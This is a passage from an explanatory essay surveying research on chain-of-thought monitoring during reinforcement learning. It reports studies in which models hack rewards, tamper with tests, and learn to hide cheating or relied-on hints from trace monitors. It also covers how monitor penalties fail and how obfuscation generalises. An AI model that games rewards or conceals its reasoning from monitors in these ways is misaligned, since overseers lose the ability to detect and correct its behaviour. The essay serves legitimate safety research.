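The multitask incentive model offers an explanation. Cheating still increased the output reward, and the penalty applied only to text that revealed the cheating, so the easiest way to avoid the penalty was to change the text.

Some invented numbers show how this could produce an early gain followed by a loss. Suppose an honest attempt passes the tests 40% of the time, a cheating attempt always passes, and the monitor never flags honest work. A run earns a reward of 1 if it passes without a flag and 0 otherwise.

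| Share of cheating that the monitor flags | Average reward for cheating | Average reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.40 |

At first, most cheating runs have traces that reveal the cheating. Honest work therefore earns more reward on average, and training makes it more common. But a cheating run that the monitor misses earns the full reward, so training also makes such runs more common. As they make up more of the cheating, the monitor flags a smaller share of it. Once that share drops below 60%, cheating again earns more reward on average than honest work, now with traces that don't reveal it.

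Honest work earns more reward than cheating only if the monitor catches a share of the cheating greater than 1 minus the honest success rate. On a problem that the agent can solve honestly only 10% of the time, the monitor would have to catch more than 90% of the cheating. The penalty is therefore weakest on hard problems, where the incentive to cheat is greatest.

Baker and colleagues did not test this explanation, but a later experiment supports parts of it. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on coding problems that it could pass by tampering with the tests. They repeated the training ten times for each kind of penalty. The model wrote no trace, so the monitors read either its answers or its internal activations. Most runs with simple penalties from these monitors still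 ended in cheating.

The researchers then made artificial monitors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. A model cannot learn to exploit random errors, because they follow no pattern. Artificial monitors with 90% or even 70% accuracy suppressed cheating at least as well as real ones whose accuracy before training was the same or higher. Wong and colleagues put the expected reward under the 90% monitor at 0.8 for cheating and about 1.25 for an honest attempt. The comparison suggests that the real monitors failed because the model learned to exploit their particular mistakes during training, not because they made too many at the start.

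Including easier problems in training also reduced cheating, as the break-even calculation would predict. When honest attempts succeed more often, cheating has less of an advantage.

### Limits and later replications

Baker and colleagues' experiment comes from one developer and concerns one family of misbehaviour. The model they trained was not a frontier model even in 2025. Their measure of cheating misses some kinds, such as hardcoded answers, so the true rates may have been higher. They describe only one form of penalty, and OpenAI's evidence for its claim that light pressure can help comes from early in training under that penalty. The experiment therefore does not show what a much smaller penalty would do over a long run.

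The cheating was also too simple to require a written plan. Baker and colleagues expect complex cheats to be harder to carry out without revealing them in the trace, but they expect this to become easier as models can do more without written reasoning.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) is the closest replication and uses short Python problems. The model was given two tests and rewarded for passing them, while a hidden third test helped to show whether the code solved the problem in general. A monitor read the trace and added a point if it saw no cheating or subtracted one if it did. Averaged over three runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheating fell for about the first 400 of 1,500 steps, then returned, and the monitor no longer detected it.

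Anwar and colleagues saw similar results with three other open models, and again when they replaced the monitor with one from a different model family. This makes it unlikely that the original result was peculiar to OpenAI's model or to GPT-4o. However, the researchers first fine-tuned their model on a few examples of cheating to make sure it would explore both strategies. Their experiment is therefore better evidence of how a penalty affects existing cheating than of whether it would stop cheating from starting.

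Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, show that a model can get a good monitor score after such training and still cheat often. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a penalty based on one of two scores computed from its traces, and ran each version three times. All six runs ended with a median score of zero, the best possible value. The model cheated in 9–16% of responses in three runs and 88–94% in the other three, compared with 98% in a run without a monitor. Each version of the penalty produced both outcomes, although only the random seed differed between its runs.

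A developer who looked only at the score could not have told the two groups apart. Zhou and Tao conclude that training against a monitor requires a separate check on behaviour, such as the held-out tests they used. The low rate of cheating in some runs may also have been temporary, because all the runs began with a mixture of honest and cheating solutions and training stopped after 120 steps.

An agent may be less open than Baker and colleagues' baseline agent even when the reward ignores its trace. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three open models on three tasks with flawed output rewards and no trace penalty. On average, the models violated the intent of the task in 87% of responses, and a monitor reading the trace flagged only 18% of those. Anwar and colleagues also saw detection drop sharply without a penalty in two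 of their environments, though adding one reduced detection further. Because output rewards can spill over into the trace in this way, a penalty may not be responsible for everything a monitor misses.

### The older case for supervising reasoning

The OpenAI result went against a common view that process supervision makes models safer. Researchers had disagreed about whether grading the steps made models more capable, but they generally thought it improved safety because it rewards only approved steps, whereas an output reward reinforces any route to the right result, including routes nobody would approve. The research organisation Ought called process supervision "safety by construction". Bowen Baker had also co-written *Let's Verify Step by Step*.

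Baker and colleagues reply that rewarding approved reasoning can make a model harder to understand, because the model may learn only to write the approved text. How much this matters depends on the task. In mathematics, the user wants the written solution, and a valid proof is valid however the model arrived at it. With a coding agent, the user wants the edits to the files, and the agent can cheat in those edits even when its trace describes an honest repair.

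A defender of the older view could answer that the OpenAI penalty was a poor example of process supervision, because the monitor never saw the edits, whereas a supervisor who approved every step would have examined them too. That seems right, but examining the edits takes much more work and requires a supervisor who can judge each one.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had long predicted this kind of obfuscation, offers a way to reconcile the two positions. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes him arguing that process rewards and outcome rewards are each fine alone but "should not be mixed". A model rewarded only for its process gains nothing extra from a successful cheat, and a model rewarded only for its outcome gains nothing by making its reasoning look better. He concedes that process rewards alone would probably produce less capable models.

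The mathematical experiments suggest that his rule is too broad. Kim and Yang got higher accuracy by mixing the two kinds of reward, while Tiwari and colleagues used a process reward alone and their solver exploited it. But neither experiment measured what a monitor could learn from the traces, which was Kokotajlo's main concern.

The essay cites a narrower rule from Kaufmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who predict that a trace reward will reduce monitorability when it conflicts with the output reward. They found this effect in their own training experiments. Baker and colleagues' rewards clearly conflicted, since the agent could not truthfully describe the easiest way to pass the tests without losing its reward.

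### The monitorability tax

OpenAI recommends that developers of frontier models avoid strong pressure on traces, and advises extreme caution even with light pressure. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this imposes what they call a monitorability tax, meaning that a developer accepts a slightly less capable model or more expensive inference to keep traces useful for monitoring. In their experiment, a developer who left the traces unpenalised would give up the extra honest solutions that the penalised agent found.

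Developers can avoid part of the monitorability tax by having a separate model summarise traces for users, instead of training the traces themselves to be suitable for users to read. Baker and colleagues see no equally easy alternative to training the traces when the goal is to improve the model's abilities or shorten its reasoning.

The best argument against the penalty is that it can hide cheating the developer could learn from. If an agent cheats openly, its developer can find the faulty environment and repair it. If the agent cheats behind clean traces, the developer sees the same record that an honest agent would produce. The penalised agent cheated less, but without the restored tests nobody would have known that it cheated at all.

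Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025) turns this into a general prohibition. He argues that developers should train only on a model's final output, and never on anything they use to find out how the model produced it. The essay repeats Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 argument that training against a detector of bad thoughts selects partly for better thoughts and partly for bad ones that are harder to detect.

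Others doubt how much the prohibition would achieve, or how long it would last. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, whose reaction Mowshowitz reprints, agrees that developers should probably leave traces alone but warns that this is not a complete solution. A sufficiently capable deceptive model could keep its deception out of the trace without being trained to. Yan and Hewitt's low detection rates show that even models with no sign of deliberate deception can leave out information a monitor needs.

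Kokotajlo expects companies to stop keeping reasoning readable once they find that models perform better with reasoning that people cannot read. Mowshowitz is less sure that the technology will develop that way. He also thinks that much of the performance lost by keeping reasoning readable is worth giving up for purely commercial reasons, because customers will spend a good deal more on a system they can trust.

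### The case for training against some monitors

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively favours more training on imperfect measures of good behaviour, including some based on traces. It draws on an argument that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind made about training on a model's internal activations. Every method of training a model to behave well rewards some imperfect stand-in for what developers want. Researchers accept this for outputs, so Nanda sees no reason in principle to forbid it for a model's internals. Experiments are needed to find out whether a particular signal survives training.

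Bronson Schoen replies that what matters is whether developers still have an independent check. After training on outputs, they can look for problems in the trace. After training on the trace, they have to look at activations, and after training on activations, they may have nothing left to check. Nanda answers that there are many ways to read activations, and that if one fails, the others may still work. Their disagreement therefore depends on how often a monitor kept out of training would make the same mistakes as the one used in training, and neither has measurements that settle it.

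Josh Levy objects more specifically that, because the monitor in the OpenAI experiment could not see the agent's edits, the agent's easiest option was to change its trace. If the monitor had seen both the edits and the trace, he argues, honest work might have been easier to learn. Baker and colleagues agree that such simple cheats could succeed only because the monitor ignored actions. They left actions out to isolate the effect of pressure on the trace.

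The essay also describes an Anthropic experiment that fits Levy's objection. Researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to put hidden flaws into code. The model could use its reasoning to get past either a monitor of the final code or a monitor of its reasoning, but reasoning no longer improved its success rate when it had to get past both. Still, letting a monitor see the output is not enough. Wong and colleagues' monitors judged the model's answers directly, and simple penalties still failed in most runs.

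Results were more encouraging with a monitor that reads internal states instead of text. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on a coding agent's activations and used its score as a penalty. Strong penalties cut cheating from 82–91% of passing solutions to 1–5%. The agent still produced honest, correct solutions, and the detector remained accurate as training changed the agent. Training against a monitor therefore does not always lead to obfuscation, though the same approach may not work with a monitor of traces, which a model can satisfy by changing a few words.

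The outcome may depend on the monitor's accuracy. According to the essay, researchers at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, trained models against lie detectors that also read activations. The models ended up lying more than 85% of the time when the detectors caught less than about 70% of lies, and less than 25% of the time when the detectors caught more than about 80%. The break-even calculation predicts such a threshold, although its position would vary with the task and the size of the penalty.

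Matt MacDermott suggests using the monitor to reject finished models instead of training on its verdicts. In his example, 10% of a developer's training methods produce a well-behaved model, and a test passes 90% of well-behaved models and 10% of the others. Out of 100 models, 9 well-behaved and 9 badly behaved ones pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being well-behaved. If the developer instead penalises failure during training, and models can easily learn to pass the test without behaving well, nearly every model passes and the chance stays at 10%.

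Baker and colleagues apply the same principle to single responses through rejection sampling, which kept cheating low among the baseline agent's accepted responses. The advantage could shrink if a developer kept adjusting the training method until a model passed the test, since those adjustments would gradually favour whatever the test misses. Korbak and colleagues raise a similar worry about using traces to repair training environments, though Baker and colleagues had found no evidence of such an effect.

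## Grading only the output

Developers can follow OpenAI's advice by leaving the trace out of the reward and grading only the output, as some already do. According to *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), the best-known published training recipes mainly reward results. These include the recipes for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Kimi K1.5, another Chinese model, whose developers judged traces largely by whether they led to a correct answer.

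Output rewards still spill over into the trace. Much of this spillover is desirable, since the training is meant to teach the model to reason in ways that lead to good outputs. But spillover can remove information that a monitor needs.

### How an output penalty changes the trace

Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, studied models that earn a reward for a task and lose some of it if the output contains something undesirable. The penalty is computed without looking at the trace, but the traces can still come to look safer than the behaviour is. The gradient for a single response shows why:

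advantage × [gradient of log P(trace, given the prompt) + gradient of log P(output, given the prompt and the trace)]

Training on the output term can change the trace too, because the same weights produce both. The trace term affects the trace more directly, by reinforcing safe-looking traces if they tend to come before safe-looking outputs.

Suppose the date-sorting model also writes the user a note about its code, and a grader subtracts a point if the note mentions stored answers. In the runs where the model does store answers, suppose half of the traces mention the plan to do so. The note mentions the stored answers 80% of the time when the trace mentions the plan, and 20% of the time when it doesn't. The average penalties are then 0.8 and 0.2, so traces that mention the plan have an average advantage of −0.3 and the others +0.3. Training therefore favours traces that leave out the plan,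 even though the grader reads only the notes and the code contains stored answers either way.

Drori and colleagues propose a remedy for each effect. To stop habits from generalising through shared weights, they have one model write the trace and another write the output. This resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to put easily measured tasks in a separate job. To stop the penalty from reinforcing safe-looking traces, they apply it only to output tokens and still train the trace on the task reward. In the example, the penalty would then give the traces no advantage, whatever the note contained.

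Neither remedy prevents both effects. A separate trace-writing model would still learn to omit the plan if the penalty counted towards its reward. A single model penalised only on its output tokens could still carry habits learned there into the trace. In Drori and colleagues' experiments, the remedies gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training. However, using two models adds cost, and restricting the penalty to the output works only if the developer can separate the penalty from the task reward.

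The damage may also extend beyond the tasks used in training. Hadida, Bhanji and colleagues (2026) penalised only the models' final actions in *Chain-of-Thought Obfuscation Learned from Output Supervision Can Generalise to Unseen Tasks*. The models learned to write traces that hid their reward hacking, including on new tasks. A developer who penalises bad outputs in one environment therefore needs to check monitorability in others.

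Korbak and colleagues point out another way traces can affect a reward meant to ignore them. If people see the traces while rating outputs, the traces may influence their ratings. A reward model trained on those ratings can then pass on the raters' preferences about traces, even if it never reads one.

### Rewards that contradict the task

In all these cases, the developer is trying to discourage something in the output. Yan and Hewitt studied a simpler problem, in which the output reward is wrong. For each of three tasks, they wrote a true reward that matched the instructions and a flawed reward that favoured something else. They trained two copies of the same model, one on each reward, with identical prompts.

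| Task | Instruction | True reward | Flawed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Answer in at most N words | 1 if the answer is within the limit | 1 if the answer exceeds the limit |
| Judging | Judge two responses fairly | Highest for equal scores | Highest for scoring Gemini's response 0.9 and Claude's 0.1 |
| Coding | Write a program that passes every test | 1 if it passes all ten tests | 1 if it passes at least one test but not all |

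The researchers set N so that each model exceeded it in only about 10% of its answers before training. For the judging task, they chose pairs of responses that people had rated equally good. The reward falls in proportion to a verdict's distance from the target scores, so a fair verdict of 0.5 each still earns 0.6 under the flawed reward. They counted a verdict as a hack if it was closer to the biased target than to the fair one, meaning it gave Gemini more than 0.7.

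They trained three open models (gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 Nano) with three random seeds for each combination of task and reward. A monitor then read the instruction, the prompt and the trace, but not the output, and judged whether the model was pursuing the stated task. The table below shows a version of the adjusted monitorability score, averaged over the three models.

| Task | Hack rate, true reward | Hack rate, flawed reward | Score with GPT-5.6 Luna | Score with GPT-4.1 mini |
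|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0% | 100% | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Judging | 0% | 98% | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coding | 14% | 62% | 0.16 | 0.10 |

On average across the tasks, the control models hacked in 5% of responses, compared with 87% under the flawed rewards. The stronger monitor flagged only 18% of hacks, so most of its errors were missed hacks.

On the length task, some answers were three times as long as the limit, while the traces mainly discussed how to stay within it. On the judging task, the traces rarely mentioned which company's model had written each response, so a stronger monitor didn't help. On the coding task, the monitor could find the bug only if the trace contained a draft of the program. In some runs, the traces shrank to phrases such as "Output code", which left the monitor nothing to check.

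Another of Yan and Hewitt's experiments suggests that the traces still affected the outputs. They gave the trained models' traces to the original, untrained models, which then wrote the outputs. On the length task, the untrained models exceeded the limit 85–93% of the time. Although the traces included discussion of keeping the answer short, they listed so many topics to cover that a long answer followed. A trace can therefore influence the output while giving a monitor the wrong impression of it.

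The judging traces also produced biased verdicts in 75–93% of cases, but this is less interesting because the traces often ended with the scores, which the untrained model copied. The bias is hard to detect from a single trace because a high score for Gemini's response could be an honest opinion. The preference becomes obvious only across many verdicts, so a monitor that compared verdicts might have done much better than one that read each trace separately.

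The flawed rewards are unusually extreme. On the length and coding tasks, a model that does exactly what the prompt asks gets no reward, and most developers would notice if every correct program scored zero. To test whether this conflict between prompt and reward caused the problem, Yan and Hewitt repeated the length experiment without mentioning the limit in the prompt, so the models could write long answers without disobeying an instruction.

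| Model | Hack rate, limit stated | Hack rate, limit removed | Score, limit stated | Score, limit removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 100% | 100% | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 100% | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Nemotron | 100% | 66% | 0.08 | 0.05 |

The average score fell only slightly, from 0.21 to 0.19, so monitorability can be low without an explicit contradiction. gpt-oss-120b became easier to monitor because its traces listed more of the topics that the answer would cover. Trace length does not explain the difference, since gpt-oss-20b wrote slightly longer traces and scored much lower.

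Drori and colleagues' remedies would probably not help here. Restricting a penalty to the output requires the developer to separate the harmful part of the reward from the useful part. In these experiments the only reward is the flawed one, so shielding the trace from it would leave the trace with no training signal.

### Reward description training

Yan and Hewitt noticed that their models tended to discuss whatever was in the prompt. They therefore tried putting a description of the reward there during training, in the hope that the models would learn to mention it. The difficulty is that a developer who doesn't know that the reward is flawed cannot simply write down the flaw. Their method, reward description training, infers a description from an initial training run:

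1. Train the model on the reward as usual. Every ten steps, sample several responses to each of 50 prompts kept out of training, and store the outputs with their rewards.
2. Select the five prompts whose responses varied most in reward. Show another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, a range of outputs for each, with their rewards, and ask it to write eight possible descriptions of what the reward favours. Its instructions warn that the stated task may not match the reward.
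3. Put each description in the original model's prompt and keep the one that raises its average reward most.
4. Start training again from the original model. For half of the responses to each prompt, include the chosen description. Then update the model as if none of the prompts had contained it.

The update in step 4 teaches the model to write the same kind of trace without the description as it wrote with the description. Including the description for only half of the responses is important. When Yan and Hewitt included it every time in early experiments, nearly all the traces mentioned the reward. Good and bad outputs then followed similar traces, so training did not favour mentioning the reward.

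Suppose instead that responses written with the description earn a point 90% of the time and those written without it 50% of the time. The group average is 0.7, so the average advantages are +0.2 and −0.2, and training favours traces that mention the reward. This is a beneficial case of the second of Drori and colleagues' effects. Candid traces become more common without anyone having to grade them, because they tend to precede rewarded outputs.

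The descriptions were often accurate. For one length model, the generator wrote that a high reward was "predicted by the response exceeding the 1,351-word limit". After training, some traces on the coding task contained the sentence "We need to produce buggy solution." The method greatly affected detection.

| Average over tasks and models | Ordinary training | Reward description training |
|---|---|---|
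| Hack rate | 87% | 79% |
| True positive rate | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| Score for detecting hacks | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Score for detecting the flawed reward | 0.17 | 0.59 |

The score in the last row measures whether the monitor can tell which reward a model was trained on, even if a particular output isn't a hack. It rose most on the coding task, where failed hacks count differently under the two scores. A program that fails every test does not earn the flawed reward, so it does not count as a hack. If the trace contains a plan to write a buggy program, a monitor that flags it is right about the model, but the flag counts as a false alarm under the hack-detection score.

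Other false alarms were real mistakes by the monitor, and these increased most for the control models on the judging task. In that task, the reward was correctly described as favouring an exact tie regardless of response quality. The models learned to repeat this description, and the monitor flagged it as a departure from fair judging. The flag is understandable out of context, because the true reward made sense only for pairs that people had rated equally.

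The generator also described flaws that did not exist. For the control version of Nemotron on the coding task, the reward depended only on the tests, but the generator wrote that it favoured programs resembling a reference solution over other correct programs. A developer who used this method on a sound reward could therefore teach a model to talk about imaginary biases.

The hack rate fell only slightly, and almost all of the drop came from two of the length models. For example, gpt-oss-120b hacked in 45% of its responses instead of all of them. Reward description training therefore makes hacking visible but does not reliably prevent it. An accurate description may be more useful for repairing the reward after the first run than for training a second model on the description. The second run is more useful when the developer cannot repair the reward or has not recognised that the description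 reveals a flaw.

### Early gains that level off

Output rewards can also make traces more informative, although these results suggest that they are bad for monitoring. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic put hints to the answers in prompts. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the trace mentioned it. They then trained a model on difficult mathematics and coding problems, rewarding only the results. At first, the share of traces that acknowledged the hint rose by 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another, relative to the starting rates. With more training, the share levelled off at 28% and 20%, so the model still left out the hint in most of the cases where it had relied on one.

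Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found a similar pattern in two small open models, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They rewarded only accuracy and format, and tested monitorability mainly with hints. The table shows the change in monitorability, averaged over both models and several subjects.

| Training data | Gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
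|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |

The early figures probably exaggerate the improvement, because they use the highest score within the first 300 steps. Even if the true score stayed constant, the highest of several noisy measurements would usually be above the first one. But noise is less likely to explain the differences between kinds of training data, since the same procedure applied to all of them.

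Training on instructions with checkable constraints improved monitorability most. When Xiong and colleagues added 600 steps of this training after 600 steps on the other subjects, the best monitorability scores were 0.64 for Qwen3-4B and 0.57 for the DeepSeek model, compared with 0.54 and 0.42 without instruction-following data. The comparison slightly favours the schedule with instruction-following data, which ran for 1,200 steps rather than 800.

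Some of their other results are less encouraging for developers of frontier models, who train on hard problems with long traces. The DeepSeek model's average monitorability was 0.21 when it trained on mathematics problems it rarely solved, compared with 0.39 when it trained on easy ones. Raising the maximum response length during training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens lowered monitorability from 0.36 to 0.29, although accuracy improved slightly.

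Improvement on hint tests may also be falsely reassuring. Xiong and colleagues found that monitorability rose when a model's answers and traces paid more attention to the prompt, and tended to fall when the answer paid more attention to the trace. Since the hints were in the prompt, a model that discusses its prompt more will mention more of them. But discussing the prompt more would not reveal an influence that is absent from it, such as a preference for Gemini learned from a flawed reward.

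That difference helps reconcile the results. Yan and Hewitt gave their control and flawed-reward models the same prompts so that a monitor could not succeed by spotting a suspicious cue. Like Xiong and colleagues' models, theirs kept discussing the prompt, but the prompt didn't contain the information the monitor needed.

It is not the whole explanation, though. In another part of the Anthropic study, the hack was a hint in the prompt pointing to a wrong but rewarded answer. Models learned to use the hint in more than 99% of cases, yet mentioned it less than 2% of the time in five of the six environments. Pavel Izmailov, a New York University researcher who works with Anthropic's reasoning team, doubts that current training encourages faithful traces. NYU Tandon's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* quotes him as saying, "I would say the chances are not very high."

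### Whether the model needs its trace

An output reward protects useful reasoning only if the reasoning helps to earn the reward. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this on 40 puzzles and reasoning tasks. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on each task, rewarding only the answer, and measured two properties of its traces before and after training.

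Causal importance measures how much the answer depends on the trace. The researchers cut the trace off after each token and recorded the probability the model gave to its eventual answer. They compared each probability with the one after the full trace, using a standard measure of the distance between distributions, and averaged the results. If the model is as sure of its answer before reasoning as afterwards, causal importance is zero.

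Sufficiency measures whether another reader can follow the reasoning. The researchers removed the answer from the trace, then asked GPT-4o mini to solve the problem twice, once from the trace alone and once from the trace and the question together. The trace counts as sufficient if both attempts give the same answer.

Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On one matrix-manipulation task, the trained model's accuracy could improve while its traces shrank to vague plans that skipped the intermediate matrices.

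Yu and colleagues then trained the model to answer immediately, without a trace. On tasks where the original traces had ended up low on both measures, this worked about as well as training with reasoning, and slightly better on average. On the other tasks, training with reasoning led to accuracy about 18 percentage points higher. This fits Korbak and colleagues' distinction between necessity and propensity. If a model can do a task without the trace, an output reward does little to keep the trace informative.

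But the model may sometimes need to reason and lack a good way of doing it. For eight tasks with nearly uninformative traces, Yu and colleagues first trained the model to imitate worked solutions from a stronger model, o3-mini. They left out the final answers so that the model would learn the method. They then trained with the output reward as before. With 512 worked solutions, causal importance finished at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency at about 0.75 instead of below 0.1. Accuracy also rose, from around 30% to as much as 63%. The output reward was the same with and without the worked solutions, so its effect on traces depends heavily on how the model reasons when training begins. Yu and colleagues also rewarded causal importance and sufficiency directly, which is a form of trace reward.

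### Drift away from readable language

A trace may also become harder to read for reasons other than concealment, such as length. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) models reasoning as a series of attempted steps, where the answer is right once enough steps have succeeded and another attempt never does harm. It proves that, in this model, continuing is always beneficial if length isn't penalised. For example, if a solution needs three successful steps and each attempt succeeds half the time, the chance of a right answer is 12.5% after three attempts, 66% after six and 95% after ten. Real traces can go wrong as they continue, so the result explains why traces tend to be long better than it predicts how long they will be.

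Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, make a similar argument about wording. They define language drift as the divergence between a model's text and the text people would write for the same prompts. They prove that an output reward sets no upper limit on drift, because it depends on the trace only through the answer. A model could write its reasoning in a private code and earn the full reward if it still reached the right answers. Training a model to imitate fixed examples does set a limit, because the model must stay close to them.

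They also prove that any limit on drift reduces the highest reward a model can earn, and conclude that developers may be unable to protect readability without losing performance. This conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports. Their measure of drift covers the answer as well as the trace, and it grows when a model stops making mistakes that people make. Suppose people get a question wrong one time in ten, and a model has the same error rate and writes exactly the traces they would. Its drift is 0. If its error rate falls to one in a thousand and its traces stay the same, its drift rises to 0.37, and at one in a million it reaches 1.06.

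Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers. They reply that if people's traces for a hard problem usually lead to wrong answers, a model that writes the same traces but answers correctly must be using the words differently. This is a reasonable point about problems beyond human ability, but it does not show how much readability a developer would have to give up on a typical task. Their experiments do not test that trade-off.

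The experiments test whether output rewards cause more drift than imitation. Sullivan and Koller trained three small models on grade-school mathematics problems, rewarding some copies for their output and training others to imitate worked solutions. They showed other language models parts of the traces, without the question, and asked them to guess the answer. With the output reward, traces from Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B were harder to follow than those from the imitation-trained copies. For Qwen2.5-1.5B there was almost no difference.

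They attribute this to novelty. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and most of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving an answer. Llama and Gemma had to learn how to solve them. If this is right, traces will drift most on the new and difficult tasks that matter most to frontier developers. But the evidence is weak, since Qwen is the only model that was already familiar with the problems, and the models differ in other ways. The imitation-trained copies also learned from readable solutions, so the comparison does not show how far the output reward moved the traces from their starting point.

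It may be possible to discourage such drift while still grading only the output. In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) have two copies of a model write each response together, with a coin toss at the start of each word deciding which copy continues. The junior copy never changes, while the senior copy learns from whether the final answer is right. If the senior starts using a private shorthand, the junior will probably continue it badly, making a wrong answer more likely. Training therefore favours reasoning that the junior can continue.

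Jiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on competition mathematics in this way. The senior alone did about as well as a model trained normally with GRPO. They then had each model take turns with the junior, one reasoning step at a time, and counted a problem as solved if at least one of four attempts was right. The tandem-trained model kept 99.8% of its solo score, compared with 94.3% for the normally trained model. The junior also predicted the tandem-trained model's traces slightly better on average than the normally trained model's, though not on AIME problems.

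This is promising evidence that reasoning can be made readable without losing much performance, at least in a small model. But as Jiao and colleagues note, the pair can succeed even if the junior doesn't understand the senior's reasoning, since the junior may correct mistakes or work out part of the solution itself. A readable trace may also fail to reveal misbehaviour. Yan and Hewitt's length models wrote in plain English about keeping to the word limit, but their answers still exceeded it.

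## Reasoning that continues after the answer is settled

Yu and colleagues measured how much an answer depends on its trace. Other researchers have asked when the model settles on that answer. If it settles early but writes as though it were still deciding, the later text is performative, meaning that it presents reasoning that does not determine the output. This makes the effects of trace rewards harder to judge, because a model trained with such a reward might have written performative text without it.

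### Three ways to read an unfinished trace

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) cut traces off at various points and used three methods to predict the model's final answer to a multiple-choice question.

One method is a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. The probe takes a weighted average of the activations for all the tokens so far and gives a probability for each answer option. On DeepSeek-R1, its predictions matched the final answer 88% of the time, averaged over all points in the trace. A probe that read one token at a time reached only 32%. Training the averaging probe on random labels gave 28%, about the same as guessing, which suggests that the successful probe was reading the answer from the activations rather than working it out itself.

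Forced answering is simpler. The researchers cut the reasoning short and write the start of the answer, leaving only the letter for the model to fill in. The probabilities the model gives to A, B, C and D show what it would answer if it had to stop reasoning at that point.

For comparison, a monitor (Gemini 2.5 Flash) read the question and the trace so far. It was instructed to infer the model's answer from the text without solving the question, and to reply "N/A" if the text gave no clear sign.

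Suppose a model must name the metal with atomic number 26, where iron is option C, and writes a 20-step trace. These invented readings show what a performative trace looks like.

| Point in the trace | Text so far | Probe's probability for C | Forced answer | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 0.35 | B | N/A |
| Step 4 | Lists the four metals | 0.94 | C | N/A |
| Step 10 | Weighs A against B | 0.95 | C | N/A |
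| Step 16 | Rules out D and chooses C | 0.97 | C | C |
| Step 20 | Repeats the case for C | 0.98 | C | C |

Both internal methods point to the answer, C, after step 4 of 20, but a reader cannot tell what the answer will be until step 16. In the 12 steps between, the text reads as if the model were still deciding. The last four steps are redundant, but they do not mislead readers about whether the model has decided.

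On a question that needs real work, the forced answer would keep changing, and the probe and the monitor would become more accurate together.

### Easy questions and hard ones

Boppana and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on MMLU-Redux, which covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which contains 198 graduate-level science questions. On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were accurate from early in the trace, and the monitor reached similar accuracy later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods were much less accurate at the start and improved gradually.

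The researchers summarised the difference in a value that compares how fast each method's accuracy rose over the trace. A value near 0 means extra text helped the monitor about as much as it helped the internal method.

| Model and questions | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
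| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is large for DeepSeek-R1 but much smaller for GPT-OSS, whose values on the hard questions are still about half those on the easy ones. The measure also does not capture a constant gap between the probe and the monitor. If the probe stayed 20 points ahead throughout, the value would be 0, so DeepSeek-R1's 0.012 does not mean that its trace revealed everything the probe could detect.

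Difficulty depends on the model as well as the question. A small model may need to reason through a question that a large model answers from memory. On MMLU-Redux, the probe's average accuracy was 55% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, 73% for a 32-billion-parameter one and 88% for DeepSeek-R1 itself.

Asked what the term "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, although the probe was already more than 90% confident in the final answer. On a question about Python 3, by contrast, the probe first predicted an answer that would have been right for Python 2. At step 38 the model began to discuss the differences between the versions, and its text and the probe's prediction changed at around the same time.

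### Backtracking and early stopping

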